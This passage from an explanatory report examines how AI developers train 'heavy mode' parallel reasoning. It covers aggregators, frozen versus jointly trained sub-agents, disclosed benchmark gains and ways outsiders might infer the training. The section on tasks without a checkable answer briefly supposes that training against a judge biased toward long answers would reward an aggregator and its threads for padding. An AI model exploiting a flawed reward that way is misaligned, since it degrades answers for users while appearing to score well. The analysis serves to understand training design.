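Moonshot also loses less by freezing its sub-agents than a heavy mode would by freezing its threads. The orchestrator writes the sub-agents' instructions, so it can learn to write instructions that produce better work without any change to the sub-agents' weights. In a heavy mode, the threads usually receive only the question, and an aggregator that starts after they finish can't influence their work.

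Instability is a concern for both designs. As training changes the threads, the aggregator has to adapt to new inputs, and changes in the aggregator alter the credit the threads receive.

### Whether later Kimi models changed this

Agent Swarm now runs on Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's newer help page, *Agent Swarm*. The page keeps the heading "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach", but this description may be out of date. The page lists the same score as the earlier page for Kimi K2.6, 33.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, puts K3's score at 91.2%, so at least part of the help page seems to describe an older system.

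The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks. Kimi's October 2026 announcement of K3.1 Pro refers to "large-scale joint RL across hundreds of downstream domains". "Joint" there means training on many subjects together, so the sub-agents could be either frozen or trained. Moonshot has stated that it freezes sub-agents and has not announced a change, but we can only guess whether it trained K3 the same way.

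Moonshot is unusually open about its training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey from May, found no other industrial system in its collection whose developer had explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Among research systems, *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) also freezes the agents that carry out the work. It rewards its orchestrator for performance, low cost and well-formed plans.

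### Results from training both parts

There is some evidence on the other side, again from systems that divide tasks. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method that trains a planner and the workers that carry out its plans, and gives each credit according to its estimated contribution. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts to be linked, the results were:

| Which parts received credit | Accuracy (%) |
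|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.0 |
| Planner only | 47.6 |
| Workers only | 48.0 |
| Planner and workers | 50.8 |

The two separate gains add up to 1.6 points, but training both parts together gained 3.8. A better plan is probably worth more when the workers can carry it out. If threads and aggregators behave the same way, experiments that improve only one will underestimate the value of training both. The evidence for that is limited because it comes from one benchmark and a different kind of system.

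A shared reward may work better, however, when combined with a reward for each agent's own task. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) compared rewards for agents that together manage a model's long-term memory. Rewarding agents only for their own tasks, or only for the shared result, worked better than training them independently. Combining the two rewards worked better than either alone, and adjusting each agent's portion of the shared reward to its contribution worked best. The equivalent for a heavy mode would be to reward each thread partly for its own correctness and partly for the success of the merge. Neither ParaGator nor SPIRAL tests this combination.

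### Tasks without a checkable answer

ByteDance chose programming partly because running the code gives a clear reward. Users of a heavy mode also ask for research reports, business advice and essays, which no test suite can grade. For these, a developer can use a language model as the judge. *Kimi K2.5* mentions a generative reward model of this type.

A judge's mistakes weaken the signal. Suppose one set of threads leads to a good merged answer 75% of the time and another set 25% of the time. With a perfect judge, their average scores differ by 50 points. If the judge is wrong at random one time in five, the averages become 65% and 35%, a difference of 30 points. The developer then needs more than three times as many merged answers to tell the two sets apart with the same confidence.

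More sampling doesn't help if the judge is consistently biased, for example toward long answers. Training only the aggregator would then make it write too much. Joint training would also reward the threads for whatever helps the aggregator write more, and the developer would no longer have unaffected threads to compare with.

Joint training requires less grading, because only the final answer has to be judged. This helps most when a task is split among sub-agents, since a sub-agent's piece often has no known answer to grade it against. The benefit is smaller in a heavy mode, where every thread answers the full question and the same judge can grade both the threads' answers and the merged one.

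*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a main agent and its sub-agents together for online research. During training, a judge estimates whether each sub-agent's report contributed to the final answer. If the contribution is unclear, the judge gives neutral credit, and the sub-agent learns from the final outcome alone. This limits the damage from doubtful judgements, but the method still relies on research questions with known answers.

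### Replacing one part at a time

AggLM worked well with threads from a stronger model, which suggests that separately trained parts are easier to upgrade. In a jointly trained system, each part has adapted to the other, so a developer who replaced the thread model would have to test whether the old aggregator still worked, and perhaps repeat the joint training.

Freezing the sub-agents also makes it possible to train the orchestrator with less compute. Moonshot first trains its orchestrator with small sub-agents and switches to larger ones later. Joint training can't use temporary substitutes like this, because it is meant to improve the sub-agents too.

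Separate training also makes faults easier to find. Zhang and colleagues tracked their verifier during its own training stage. It recognised about 96% of correct programs throughout, while the share of the programs it approved that were correct rose from 78% to 89%. This showed them that the verifier's weakness was approving bad programs and that training was reducing it. A developer could take the same measurements in a jointly trained system, but the reward for the final answer would not directly train the verifier to improve on them.

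Moonshot also divides other training work. According to genaiassembling, Kimi K3 began as nine specialist models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot then trained a single model to reproduce what the nine had learned.

The separation is harder to maintain when one set of weights fills both roles. *From Delegation to Coordination* points out that if a developer trains the main agent against frozen sub-agents and then uses the updated weights for both, the main agent directs sub-agents it never trained with. The same can happen in a heavy mode if the developer trains a shared model to merge stored threads. The developer can keep using the old weights to generate the threads, but then has to run two models.

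## What developers of open-weight products say about their heavy modes

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The model itself writes one chain of reasoning at a time, so a heavy mode also needs software that runs several chains and merges them. Outsiders can't tell from the weights how the merging works or which rewards were used in training, so they have to rely on what the developer discloses. Meituan, StepFun and Moonshot AI have each described a heavy mode for an open-weight model, though Moonshot did so in a footnote.

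### Meituan's LongCat

In January 2026, Meituan released LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, a 560-billion-parameter reasoning model. Users of its chat site can turn on a "Heavy Thinking Mode". The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) says the details of other heavy modes "remain largely undisclosed" and describes LongCat's own two-stage design.

The model first writes several threads at once. *flash thinking*, an apparently unofficial page, puts the number at eight. A summary model then reads the threads and writes the merged answer. The two stages can use the same weights or two different models.

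The summary prompt contains only each thread's final reply, not the long reasoning that precedes it. The team describes the second stage as combining the threads' "intermediate reasoning", but the summary model can use only the reasoning that a thread repeats in its reply. In the primes example, where the three threads ended on 67, 58 and 58, the summary model would receive the one complete list of primes only if thread 1 had included it in its reply. Leaving out the earlier reasoning keeps the prompt much shorter.

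The mode also has to work in a conversation. A memory module stores earlier messages, and the summary model writes in the style and format of an ordinary reply, so the software can add the merged answer straight to the history. The team doesn't discuss a drawback of this, which is that an error in one merged answer can carry over into later ones. Suppose a user asks for the sum of the primes below 20, gets 77, and then asks for the sum of those below 30. A new thread can start from 77, add 23 and 29, and reach 129. But if the first merged answer was 58, every thread may start from 58 and reach 110, and a mistake shared by every thread is harder for an aggregator to catch than a mistake in only some of them.

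According to a mirrored copy of the summary model's card, LongCat can run the second stage repeatedly by feeding the merged answers back into the summary model, much like the recursive merging that Venkatraman and colleagues tested. The card also describes sampling the threads at a fairly high temperature to make them more varied.

Finally, Meituan added a reinforcement learning stage for the summary phase. This is the part of the disclosure that determines the system's grade.

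### Which weights Meituan trained

Meituan lists LongCat-HeavyMode-Summary on Hugging Face as a separate release from its thinking model, LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601. Meituan's model card describes the summary model as "further trained based on" the thinking model, with an extra reinforcement learning stage aimed at summarising.

This order of events implies that the extra stage did not change the thread model, which supports the reading that Meituan trained only the aggregator. Meituan started with the thinking model and trained a copy of it further to produce the summary model. Joint training would have changed the thread model's weights too.

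In the main text of its report, Meituan doesn't specify the reward used in the extra stage. It was probably based on whether the merged answer succeeded, perhaps with something added for matching the required format, but this is a guess. Meituan also doesn't specify there whether the threads used in training came from a stored pool or were newly generated.

Keeping two sets of weights protects the ordinary mode. Aggarwal and colleagues found that training a shared model only on merging made its first attempts worse. Meituan's thread model avoids this problem because it has its own weights, but this setup requires running a second very large model. Each copy takes up about 1.1 terabytes at 16 bits per weight.

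The LongCat team also uses the phrase "end-to-end" about its training, but in the abstract it refers to designing the data, training environments, algorithms and computing systems together, not to the heavy mode. A reader who sees the phrase next to the description of Heavy Thinking could easily mistake it for a claim of joint training.

### StepFun's STEP3-VL-10B

StepFun describes its training more fully. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), from its Multimodal Intelligence Team, describes a 10-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text. The model's parallel mode uses PaCoRe, StepFun's method of training a model to merge stored threads.

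The team first trained the model on single chains, with 600 rounds of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and 300 on human preferences. The merging stage came last and proceeded as follows:

1. The team already had 24 threads for each problem, which it had generated to measure difficulty. It kept the problems that some threads solved and others didn't, and stored the threads as a "message cache pool".
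2. It put 16 to 24 of a problem's threads into a prompt and had the model write merged answers.
3. It kept only the problems that the model still got right some of the time and wrong some of the time.
4. It trained the model on the remaining problems for 500 iterations. Each iteration used 64 prompts, with 16 merged answers per prompt.

That makes 512,000 merged answers, about one in thirteen of the responses in the model's reinforcement learning. Their share of the compute is probably larger, because the merging prompts are long.

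The sample size affects what the model practises. If the team drew threads without repetition, a prompt with 16 of the 24 threads includes any given thread two-thirds of the time, so even a single right thread in the pool usually appears in the prompt. With nine or more right threads, every prompt contains at least one. The training therefore mostly rewards finding a right answer among the threads, and gives the model much less practice at recovering when all of them are wrong.

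For general visual tasks, the team checked answers with another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which can accept the same answer in a different form but penalises a right answer that rests on faulty reasoning. A merged answer that copies a lucky guess could therefore lose its reward.

StepFun describes this stage as "strict on-policy", meaning that the model being trained writes the responses that earn the rewards, which here are the merged answers. The threads still come from the pool. The team generated them to choose problems for the earlier training, so they probably came from a weaker version of the model than the one users now run. This is aggregator-only training, although the same weights write the threads and merge them.

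In one published example, the model merged answers in a way that a vote can't. The task was to mark a location in an image, and the threads gave slightly different horizontal coordinates, such as 220, 227 and 228. The model compared them and looked for a value near the middle of the range. An exact-match vote would have counted each coordinate as a separate answer.

In future work, StepFun also hopes to teach the model to reach such results without parallel threads by training it on its own records of parallel reasoning. The merging would then influence how the model writes a single chain. However, the model would learn by imitating finished examples, and no reward for a merged answer would pass back to the threads that contributed to it.

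### Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot's disclosure is much shorter. In a footnote on the Kimi K2 Thinking model page, Moonshot says the heavy mode runs eight trajectories in parallel, then "reflectively aggregates all outputs" into the final result. The launch announcement repeats the footnote almost word for word. Neither page describes any training for the merging.

The word "reflectively" suggests that a language model reads the eight outputs, so the aggregator probably doesn't just take a vote. K2 Thinking probably does its own merging, since the pages don't mention a separate summary model. The footnote is compatible with prompting a model that wasn't trained to merge, training only the aggregator, or even joint training.

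Moonshot advertises other training work on the same pages, including training that lets the model run at lower numerical precision, but doesn't mention a trained aggregator, which it would have had a reason to advertise too. This is only weak evidence that Moonshot did no special training, because the description of the heavy mode appears in the notes on how Moonshot ran its tests, where a reader wouldn't expect an account of training.

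Outside tests don't settle whether a prompt is enough either. Wang and colleagues' prompted merging beat voting with K2 Thinking on science questions, which seems to suggest that it is, but they used the weights Moonshot released. If Moonshot had already trained those weights to merge answers, that training would have improved the result, and the experiment couldn't have detected it.

The phrase "end-to-end trained" on the pages refers to switching between reasoning and using tools within one chain, so it isn't evidence about how the threads and the aggregator are trained. Moonshot's later decision to freeze the sub-agents in *Kimi K2.5* isn't evidence about this either, because that system divides a task among agents.

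### Gains over a single thread

All three developers report scores with and without the heavy mode. Each cell below shows the percentage score for one thread, followed by that for the heavy mode.

| Benchmark | LongCat | STEP3-VL-10B | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 99.6 → 100.0 | 87.7 → 94.4 | 99.1 → 100.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 93.4 → 97.5 | 78.2 → 92.1 | 95.1 → 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad problems) | 78.6 → 86.8 | 62.1 → 76.7 | Not reported |
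| GPQA-Diamond | 80.5 → 85.2 | 70.8 → 74.0 | Not reported |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | Not reported | Not reported | 44.9 → 51.0 |

Kimi's single-thread figures come from runs with tools. Moonshot doesn't specify whether the heavy mode's threads had the same tools, but the comparison would make little sense if they didn't. LongCat could run code on the mathematics problems.

LongCat and Kimi had little room to improve on the competition sets. Kimi's gain on HMMT 2025 is less than one problem out of 30. Its 6-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is better evidence because that test has thousands of questions. LongCat's clearest gain outside the table is on AMO-Bench, a set of 50 very hard problems in English and Chinese versions. The heavy mode added 4.4 points in English and 10.7 in Chinese, so the gain can depend a lot on the language of the question.

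Meituan also says the mode is effective for agents that use tools over many steps. But its main results table includes heavy-mode scores only for mathematics and GPQA-Diamond, not for coding, online search or tool use.

STEP3-VL-10B was the weakest of the three models on its own and gained the most on the two competition sets. Merging 16 threads also helped on some visual tasks. On All-Angles-Bench, which tests spatial understanding across several views of a scene, the score rose from 57.2% to 64.7%. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, hardly changed, rising from 75.8% to 76.4%. Three scores in StepFun's own comparison fell, although the company writes that the parallel mode "consistently surpasses" the ordinary one. Two of them fell very slightly, and the third, on a general test of image understanding called M3GIA, fell by nearly 5 points.

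These figures can't show how much the aggregator's training contributed, because each compares a complete heavy mode with a single thread. To isolate the effect of training, a developer would have to give the same threads to trained and untrained versions of the aggregator.

None of the three makes that comparison in its main results. The LongCat team writes that heavy thinking always beats majority voting and that its lead grows with more computation, but gives no figures in the main text. Even with figures, a win over voting would reflect both the benefit of reading the threads and the benefit of the extra training. The thinking model may already have been good at merging, because Meituan had also trained it to judge its own solutions whenever its ordinary reinforcement learning stalled.

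Outsiders could run the missing test on LongCat because both sets of weights are public. They could give the thinking model and the summary model the same threads and prompt, and the difference in accuracy would be the gain from the extra stage. The obstacle is the cost of running models this large, and few people seem to have tried. The copied card shows five downloads of the summary model in the previous month.

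The same test isn't possible for Kimi K2 Thinking because Moonshot released only one set of weights. For STEP3-VL-10B, the test would require a copy of the model saved just before the merging stage.

### Later open-weight releases

The benchmark table in Moonshot's July 2026 launch announcement for *Kimi K3* has no heavy-mode row. Moonshot ran its tests at "max" thinking effort, the default at launch, and planned to add low and high settings later. An effort setting isn't evidence of parallel threads, because higher effort can also mean a longer chain of reasoning. The table includes pass@5 scores on ZeroBench, a set of difficult visual questions, but these involve no aggregator.

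Moonshot doesn't explain the missing row. One possible reason is that a better model needs heavy mode less. K3 scored 56.0% on the full Humanity's Last Exam with tools, while K2 Thinking scored 51.0% in heavy mode on only the text questions, so the comparison is rough. Moonshot still splits some tasks among agents that run in parallel. In one example from the announcement, K3 used more than 20 sub-agents at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events.

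In October, Kimi introduced K3.1 Pro and a "Highspeed" version that runs two to three times as fast. The weights are available from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, so other developers can build their own heavy mode around the model. The introduction to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, a later model with 1.6 trillion parameters, focuses on coding and agent tasks and does not mention Heavy Thinking.

Developers have disclosed no aggregator for these later models, so there is nothing to classify. A company could still run parallel threads on its own servers without announcing it, and the downloadable weights wouldn't show it.

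| Product | Aggregator | Disclosed training for merging | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | Separate summary model that reads the threads' replies | Extra reinforcement learning stage for the summary phase | Aggregator-only training |
| STEP3-VL-10B | The same model that writes the threads | 500 iterations on stored threads, with rewards for merged answers | Aggregator-only training |
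| Kimi K2 Thinking | Probably the same model, reading eight outputs | None | Can't be determined |
| Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and LongCat-2.0 | No heavy mode in their introductions | None | Nothing to classify |

The table covers only three developers. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral also release open-weight models, and their practices may differ.

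## What OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so outsiders can't run even the tests that are possible with LongCat. The evidence comes from the companies' safety documents, launch posts and developer guides. The companies describe in some detail how their parallel modes run, but they write much less about training and don't specify a reward for the merged answer.

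### OpenAI's Pro setting

OpenAI's heavy mode is called Pro. The *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025), the safety document for that model, introduces gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is the ordinary reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, run with "a setting that makes use of parallel test time compute". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) uses the same phrase for GPT-5.5 Pro and calls it "the same underlying model" as GPT-5.5.

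Developers used to reach Pro through a separate model name. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tells them to keep their current model and set its reasoning mode to "pro". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists pro mode among the features GPT-6 shares with GPT-5.6.

These statements imply that Pro's threads come from the same weights as ordinary answers. They also suggest that those weights do the merging, but OpenAI doesn't state this, and a "setting" could include an extra component such as a scoring model. Pro is unlikely to rely on a majority vote alone, because it also takes requests for code and long documents.

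Pro and the standard mode could share weights even if OpenAI trained the merging. Suppose its reinforcement learning used some prompts with only a question and others with a question and eight threads to merge. Training would still produce a single model. StepFun trained STEP3-VL-10B in roughly this way. OpenAI's standard mode would give the model only the first kind of prompt, and Pro would give it both. OpenAI could then truthfully call Pro the same underlying model with a different setting, but that description would be just as accurate if OpenAI had only written a good merging prompt.

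It does count against a design like LongCat's, with its separate summary model.

### What OpenAI writes about training

OpenAI's system cards describe reinforcement learning in almost the same words each time. According to the cards, the models can produce a long internal chain of thought, and they learn to refine their thinking, "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". The passage doesn't mention multiple chains or merging, and a model can do everything it describes within a single chain.

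The passage leaves out at least one kind of parallel training that OpenAI did, so it can't rule out such training. It appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), but in August OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-5.6 with multi-agent orchestration. The passage appears again in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), and seems to be a standard summary that OpenAI reuses for each model.

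OpenAI writes in its developer guide that pro mode "aggregates the model work performed to produce the final answer" and bills the tokens at the model's standard rates. "Aggregates" here means adding up work for the bill, not merging answers. The wording suggests several pieces of work, but it would also be true of a single long chain of reasoning.

*GPT-5.4 pro*, OpenAI's document on one of its older Pro models, says the model is available only through one of the company's APIs so that it can support "multi-turn model interactions before responding". This suggests several rounds of model activity between the request and the reply. Those rounds could include merging parallel threads, but they could also be a single chain of reasoning that stops to use tools.

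### OpenAI's ultra setting

In July 2026, OpenAI added a second parallel product, "ultra", which coordinates four agents in parallel by default (launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6*, 2026). ChatGPT offers ultra alongside GPT‑5.6 Sol Pro (Sol is the largest model in the GPT‑5.6 family), so the two are different modes.

OpenAI has described ultra much more fully than Pro. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), from 13 August, explains that a primary agent delegates tasks to subagents, which work in parallel and return their output for "final synthesis". Developers can use the same mechanism in their own software. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the documentation for that feature, gives the details:

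- The root agent can create subagents, send them messages, give them more work, wait for them and interrupt them.
- The subagents use the same model and tools as the root agent.
- OpenAI's software adds written instructions for both the root agent and the subagents.
- Up to three subagents are active at once by default. With the root agent, that makes four, the same number as in ultra.
- The root agent writes the final answer.

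Ultra mainly divides work, like Moonshot's Agent Swarm, but it can also make several attempts at the same problem, much as a heavy mode does. OpenAI lists "exploring separate approaches to a problem concurrently" as a suitable use. For the primes question, the root agent could have one subagent list the primes and another check the list, or it could have three subagents solve the whole problem in different ways. Even in the second case, the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because the root agent writes each subagent's task and the agents can exchange messages while they work.

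OpenAI reports three results for Sol with and without ultra:

| Benchmark | Sol (%) | Sol with ultra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating software vulnerabilities) | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.8 | 91.9 |

(The announcement's text credits the 92.2% to Sol, but the results table lists it under ultra.) OpenAI also reports that extra agents give stronger results in less time but use more tokens. It compares them with one agent working alone, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from training the model to coordinate agents and how much comes from having more agents.

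### "End-to-end" at OpenAI

OpenAI's builder's guide contains the most direct statement about training from any of the five companies. OpenAI writes that it "trained GPT‑5.6 end-to-end with three complementary architectural interventions". One is "native multi-agent orchestration". The other two let the model keep its earlier reasoning during long tasks and write small programs to run its tools.

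Taken at face value, this means the model was trained with the multi-agent tools before release, so ultra doesn't rely on prompting alone to coordinate agents. OpenAI also says it trained GPT-6 Astra, its next-generation model, to split up a task and hand the parts to subagents. That training probably included writing the final synthesis, since a delegated task isn't finished until the root agent has used the subagents' reports.

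But "end-to-end" here covers a list of features, two of which are unrelated to merging. It could mean that OpenAI trained on whole tasks with all the features switched on. If so, OpenAI could have trained the agents in at least three ways. It could have trained only the root agent and treated the subagents' reports as outside information, as Moonshot did. It could have given the root agent and subagents their own rewards, or given all of them credit for the final result. Only the last is end-to-end training in the strict sense. OpenAI doesn't mention a reward or say in its guide whether the orchestration training was reinforcement learning. The model could have learned some of the orchestration by imitating good examples.

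The root agent and subagents use the same weights when the product runs, but that doesn't show how the subagents were trained, because they could have run on an older frozen copy during training.

OpenAI warns developers that GPT-6 Astra may delegate less often than they want, and supplies a prompt that encourages it to delegate more. Moonshot found that an orchestrator can end up doing all the work alone unless its training includes a bonus for creating subagents. Astra's low rate of delegation could therefore come from training that rewarded results and gave little or no bonus for delegation. This is only a guess, because the behavior would fit equally well if OpenAI had deliberately discouraged delegation to save tokens.

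None of these statements mentions Pro, and it is unknown whether OpenAI trained the models on Pro's own kind of merging. A model trained to combine reports from subagents would probably also be better at merging complete threads.

### Google's Deep Think

Google announced the main facts about Deep Think in two posts less than a month apart. In the first, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported that an advanced version solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. They wrote that the model can "simultaneously explore and combine multiple possible solutions" before it answers. They also described extra training with "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that can use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving.

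Google designed parts of that system by hand. It gave the model a curated collection of good solutions and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. Luong and Lockhart use "end-to-end" only to mean that the model turned the official problem text into a written proof in ordinary language. A year earlier, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for Google's systems.

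Google published the second post, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, in August 2025, when it released a faster version to subscribers. The post describes a model that generates many ideas at once and considers them together, "even revising or combining different ideas over time". It adds that new reinforcement learning techniques "encourage the model to make use of these extended reasoning paths".

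Google describes Deep Think as revising or combining different ideas, which rules out a plain vote because a vote can do neither. A language model therefore almost certainly reads the ideas and writes the answer from them.

However, the ideas may not come from independent threads. The phrase "over time" suggests that Deep Think combines ideas more than once. Jack Rae, a Google DeepMind researcher, similarly described "parallel chains of thought that can integrate with each other" in a conference talk quoted in TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025). This could mean repeated rounds of merging, as in the recursive method that Venkatraman and colleagues tested, or chains that exchange information while they are still running. Either design would make credit assignment harder than in a single merge, because a good idea could pass through several chains before it reached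 the answer.

### Four readings of one sentence

InfoQ (2025) took Google's sentence about "these extended reasoning paths" to mean that the training encourages the model to test several hypotheses at once, while TechTarget took it to mean support for longer reasoning chains. Google's wording allows both readings and at least two others.

| Reading | What the training would reward | What supports it |
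|---|---|---|
| Longer chains | Each chain's own answer, with more time to think | Google's previous sentence is about extending "thinking time" |
| More useful threads | Sets of threads that contain a right answer or different approaches | The passage as a whole is about exploring many ideas in parallel |
| Trained merging | The merged answer, with the threads taken as given | To "make use of" paths could mean reading them and combining them |
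| Joint training | The merged answer, with credit for the threads as well | Nothing beyond the fact that the wording doesn't exclude it |

Under the first reading, Deep Think could still merge its threads using only a prompt. The second reading leaves the aggregator's training unspecified, so by itself it doesn't fit any of the five grades. The third would be aggregator-only training, and the fourth would be end-to-end training in the strict sense.

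The grammar best supports the first reading, since "extended" echoes the sentence before it. The official model card also fits this reading. In the passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, Google repeats the olympiad team's phrase about multi-step reasoning data and doesn't mention parallel chains. A developer could use such data to train single long chains.

On the other side, Google calls its techniques "novel". Reinforcement learning on long single chains was already common by August 2025, so the word suggests something more, though companies often use it loosely. "Encourage" also fits a bonus for using parallel reasoning, such as the one in Parallel-R1, better than it fits training that only rewarded correct answers. TechTalks considered the new algorithm the key component of Deep Think and pointed out at the time that Google gave no details of it. Trained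 merging remains plausible, but Google has not claimed it in these posts.

### Deep Think since 2025

Google's later announcements also emphasise parallel reasoning. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, reported scores of 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 with code execution. Doshi attributed the scores to "advanced parallel reasoning to explore multiple hypotheses simultaneously". This explanation doesn't separate the effect of merging from the effects of the parallel threads or a better underlying model.

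Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, the product page for the February 2026 version, describes how a Duke University laboratory used it to improve methods for growing crystals and how the mathematician Lisa Carbone used it to review a specialised paper. A vote couldn't merge answers to requests like these, which further supports the idea that the aggregator reads the candidate answers.

In October 2026, Google moved to a new generation of models. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google's statements about reinforcement learning for Deep Think date from 2025 and concern Gemini 2.5, so applying them to a Gemini 4 model means assuming that Google kept the method through two changes of generation.

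### xAI's agents and their leader

When xAI launched Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025, Elon Musk said that its agents compare their work and that the result isn't a simple majority vote. His description rules out the simplest fixed merging rule, but it fits both a prompted aggregator and a trained one, because either can read and compare answers.

xAI's current documentation is more specific. SpaceXSI's *Multi Agent*, which uses the company's newer name, covers a model called grok-4.20-multi-agent. That was still the only supported model when the company last updated the page, on 24 November 2026. A request starts either 4 or 16 agents, which "discuss and collaborate on your query". A leader agent then synthesises the discussion and presents the answer.

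So Grok's aggregator is a language model, and the agents influence one another before it writes, unlike in a heavy mode with independent threads. Their discussion can spread a good idea or a mistake before the final merge. If it spreads a mistake, the agents may agree only because one persuaded the others, and the leader has to merge their answers. The agents may also divide the work, since SpaceXSI writes that they specialise in aspects of the research such as searching the web or analysing data.

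The documentation doesn't describe any training. The closest statement is that the model is "optimized for orchestrating multiple agents that collaborate on research tasks", which could mean reinforcement learning, written instructions or a choice of settings. The separate model name doesn't show that there was training either, because a company can give the same weights a new name when it runs them with different software.

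The documentation names only the leader's role among the Grok agents. It doesn't support some blogs' claims that the agents have individual names and learn from debating one another. A discussion during one request doesn't change any weights. For debate to train the agents, xAI would have to reward the outcome and update the model.

### Meta and Anthropic

Meta has disclosed less. Its Muse models have a Contemplating mode that runs several agents in parallel, but that description does not cover how the mode was trained.

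Meta's researchers have published several methods for merging answers, but no known statement from Meta connects any of them to Contemplating mode. The methods include AggLM, ParaGator and one in which a model writes several drafts and then refines them into a single answer. The papers are good evidence that Meta has people who know how to train a merging step, but a company may try many methods in research and put few of them into products. Even if Contemplating mode uses one of these methods, its grade would depend on which. AggLM trains only the aggregator, while ParaGator trains the threads and the aggregator on separate rewards.

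In notes to some of the benchmark scores it published in 2025, Anthropic said it had produced them by running many attempts in parallel and using a scoring model to choose one. This is best-of-n selection, which needs no training on the merged answer.

In the notes, Anthropic explains how it produced particular scores. The notes don't establish that Claude users receive answers chosen the same way, and they can't be used to describe the newer Claude models.

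### Testing a heavy mode from outside

An outsider could try to find out by experiment whether the merging is trained end to end. For example, they could ask the standard model the same question eight times, give it the eight replies with a merging prompt, and compare the results with those of the official heavy mode. If the official mode does much better, training might be the reason.

It might also have more threads, longer ones or a better prompt. OpenAI doesn't return the text of a model's reasoning to developers, so the outsider's aggregator gets only the replies, while OpenAI's own may have access to the full chains. A tie would be just as hard to interpret, because if OpenAI had already trained the standard model to merge, the imitation would benefit from the same training.

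A large gain over single answers is also weak evidence that the merging is trained, because Wang and colleagues gained about 12 points with GPT-5 on BeyondAIME from a prompt alone. If the heavy mode correctly answered questions that most threads got wrong, that would rule out a vote. It wouldn't show that the merging is trained, because untrained aggregators also get some of those questions right.

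Results from OpenAI show how hard it is to separate the effects of software and training. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in unfamiliar interactive environments, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the standard test software. The same model scored 38.3% when the software retained its reasoning and compressed long histories. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.6 to work with these features, so turning them on made use of training the standard software had left unused. An outsider who saw only the two scores might have guessed that the second came from a better-trained model. A heavy mode could also depend on both software and training in this way.

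The messages that agents exchange might be better evidence of how they were trained than their scores are. OpenAI warns that messages between GPT-6 agents may contain grammar or spacing errors, and offers a prompt that asks for legible ones. If training rewarded only the final result, messages would have to be useful to another copy of the model but not pleasant to read, so their style could drift. Such errors are therefore a possible sign that reinforcement learning shaped how the agents communicate, though they could also result from training the model to save tokens. The warning is about the multi-agent feature, so it isn't evidence about Pro.

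### Prices, token counts and names

Prices are even less informative. OpenAI charges $180 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4 pro and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, in both standard and pro mode. The sixfold difference doesn't show that Pro runs six threads, because the prices are for different models and also reflect OpenAI's profit margin and its choice of which tokens to charge for. OpenAI may have changed only its billing when it moved pro mode to standard rates.

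Token counts are better evidence, because at standard rates the bill reflects the work done. Suppose a question uses 10,000 output tokens in standard mode and 90,000 in pro mode, or $0.30 and $2.70 at Sol's prices. The 90,000 tokens could come from eight threads of 10,000 and a merge of 10,000, from four threads of 20,000 and the same merge, or from one very long chain. All three would cost the same, and the bill for the first two would be the same whether or not the aggregator had been trained with reinforcement learning.

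xAI's system seems more promising because the user can choose the number of agents and sees the total number of tokens. If 16 agents use about four times as many tokens as 4, each may be attempting the whole question. But the count would look the same if each agent took a separate subtask of similar length. The agents' own messages and reasoning would distinguish the two cases, but SpaceXSI returns them only in encrypted form, and only when the developer asks for them.

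If a mode uses four times as many tokens in about the same time, it probably ran several chains in parallel. Response times don't show how the software merged those chains, and a busy server can hide the pattern.

Product names and settings can be misleading. GPT-5.5 Pro had its own product name although it used the same underlying model as GPT-5.5. "Effort" also means different things at different companies. In OpenAI's interface, it controls how much the model reasons and is independent of pro mode. In Grok's multi-agent model, which can be called through the same type of interface, low or medium effort starts 4 agents and high effort starts 16. Neither effort setting describes what the company rewarded during training.

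## What the answer changes for safety training and testing

Suppose a lawyer asks a heavy mode for precedents. One thread returns a made-up case, and another returns a real case with a warning that a later court may have overturned it. The merged answer cites both cases but omits the warning. The made-up case came from a thread, and the warning was lost in the merge. Whether training can correct these errors depends on which parts of the system the reward updates.

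### What training can correct in each grade

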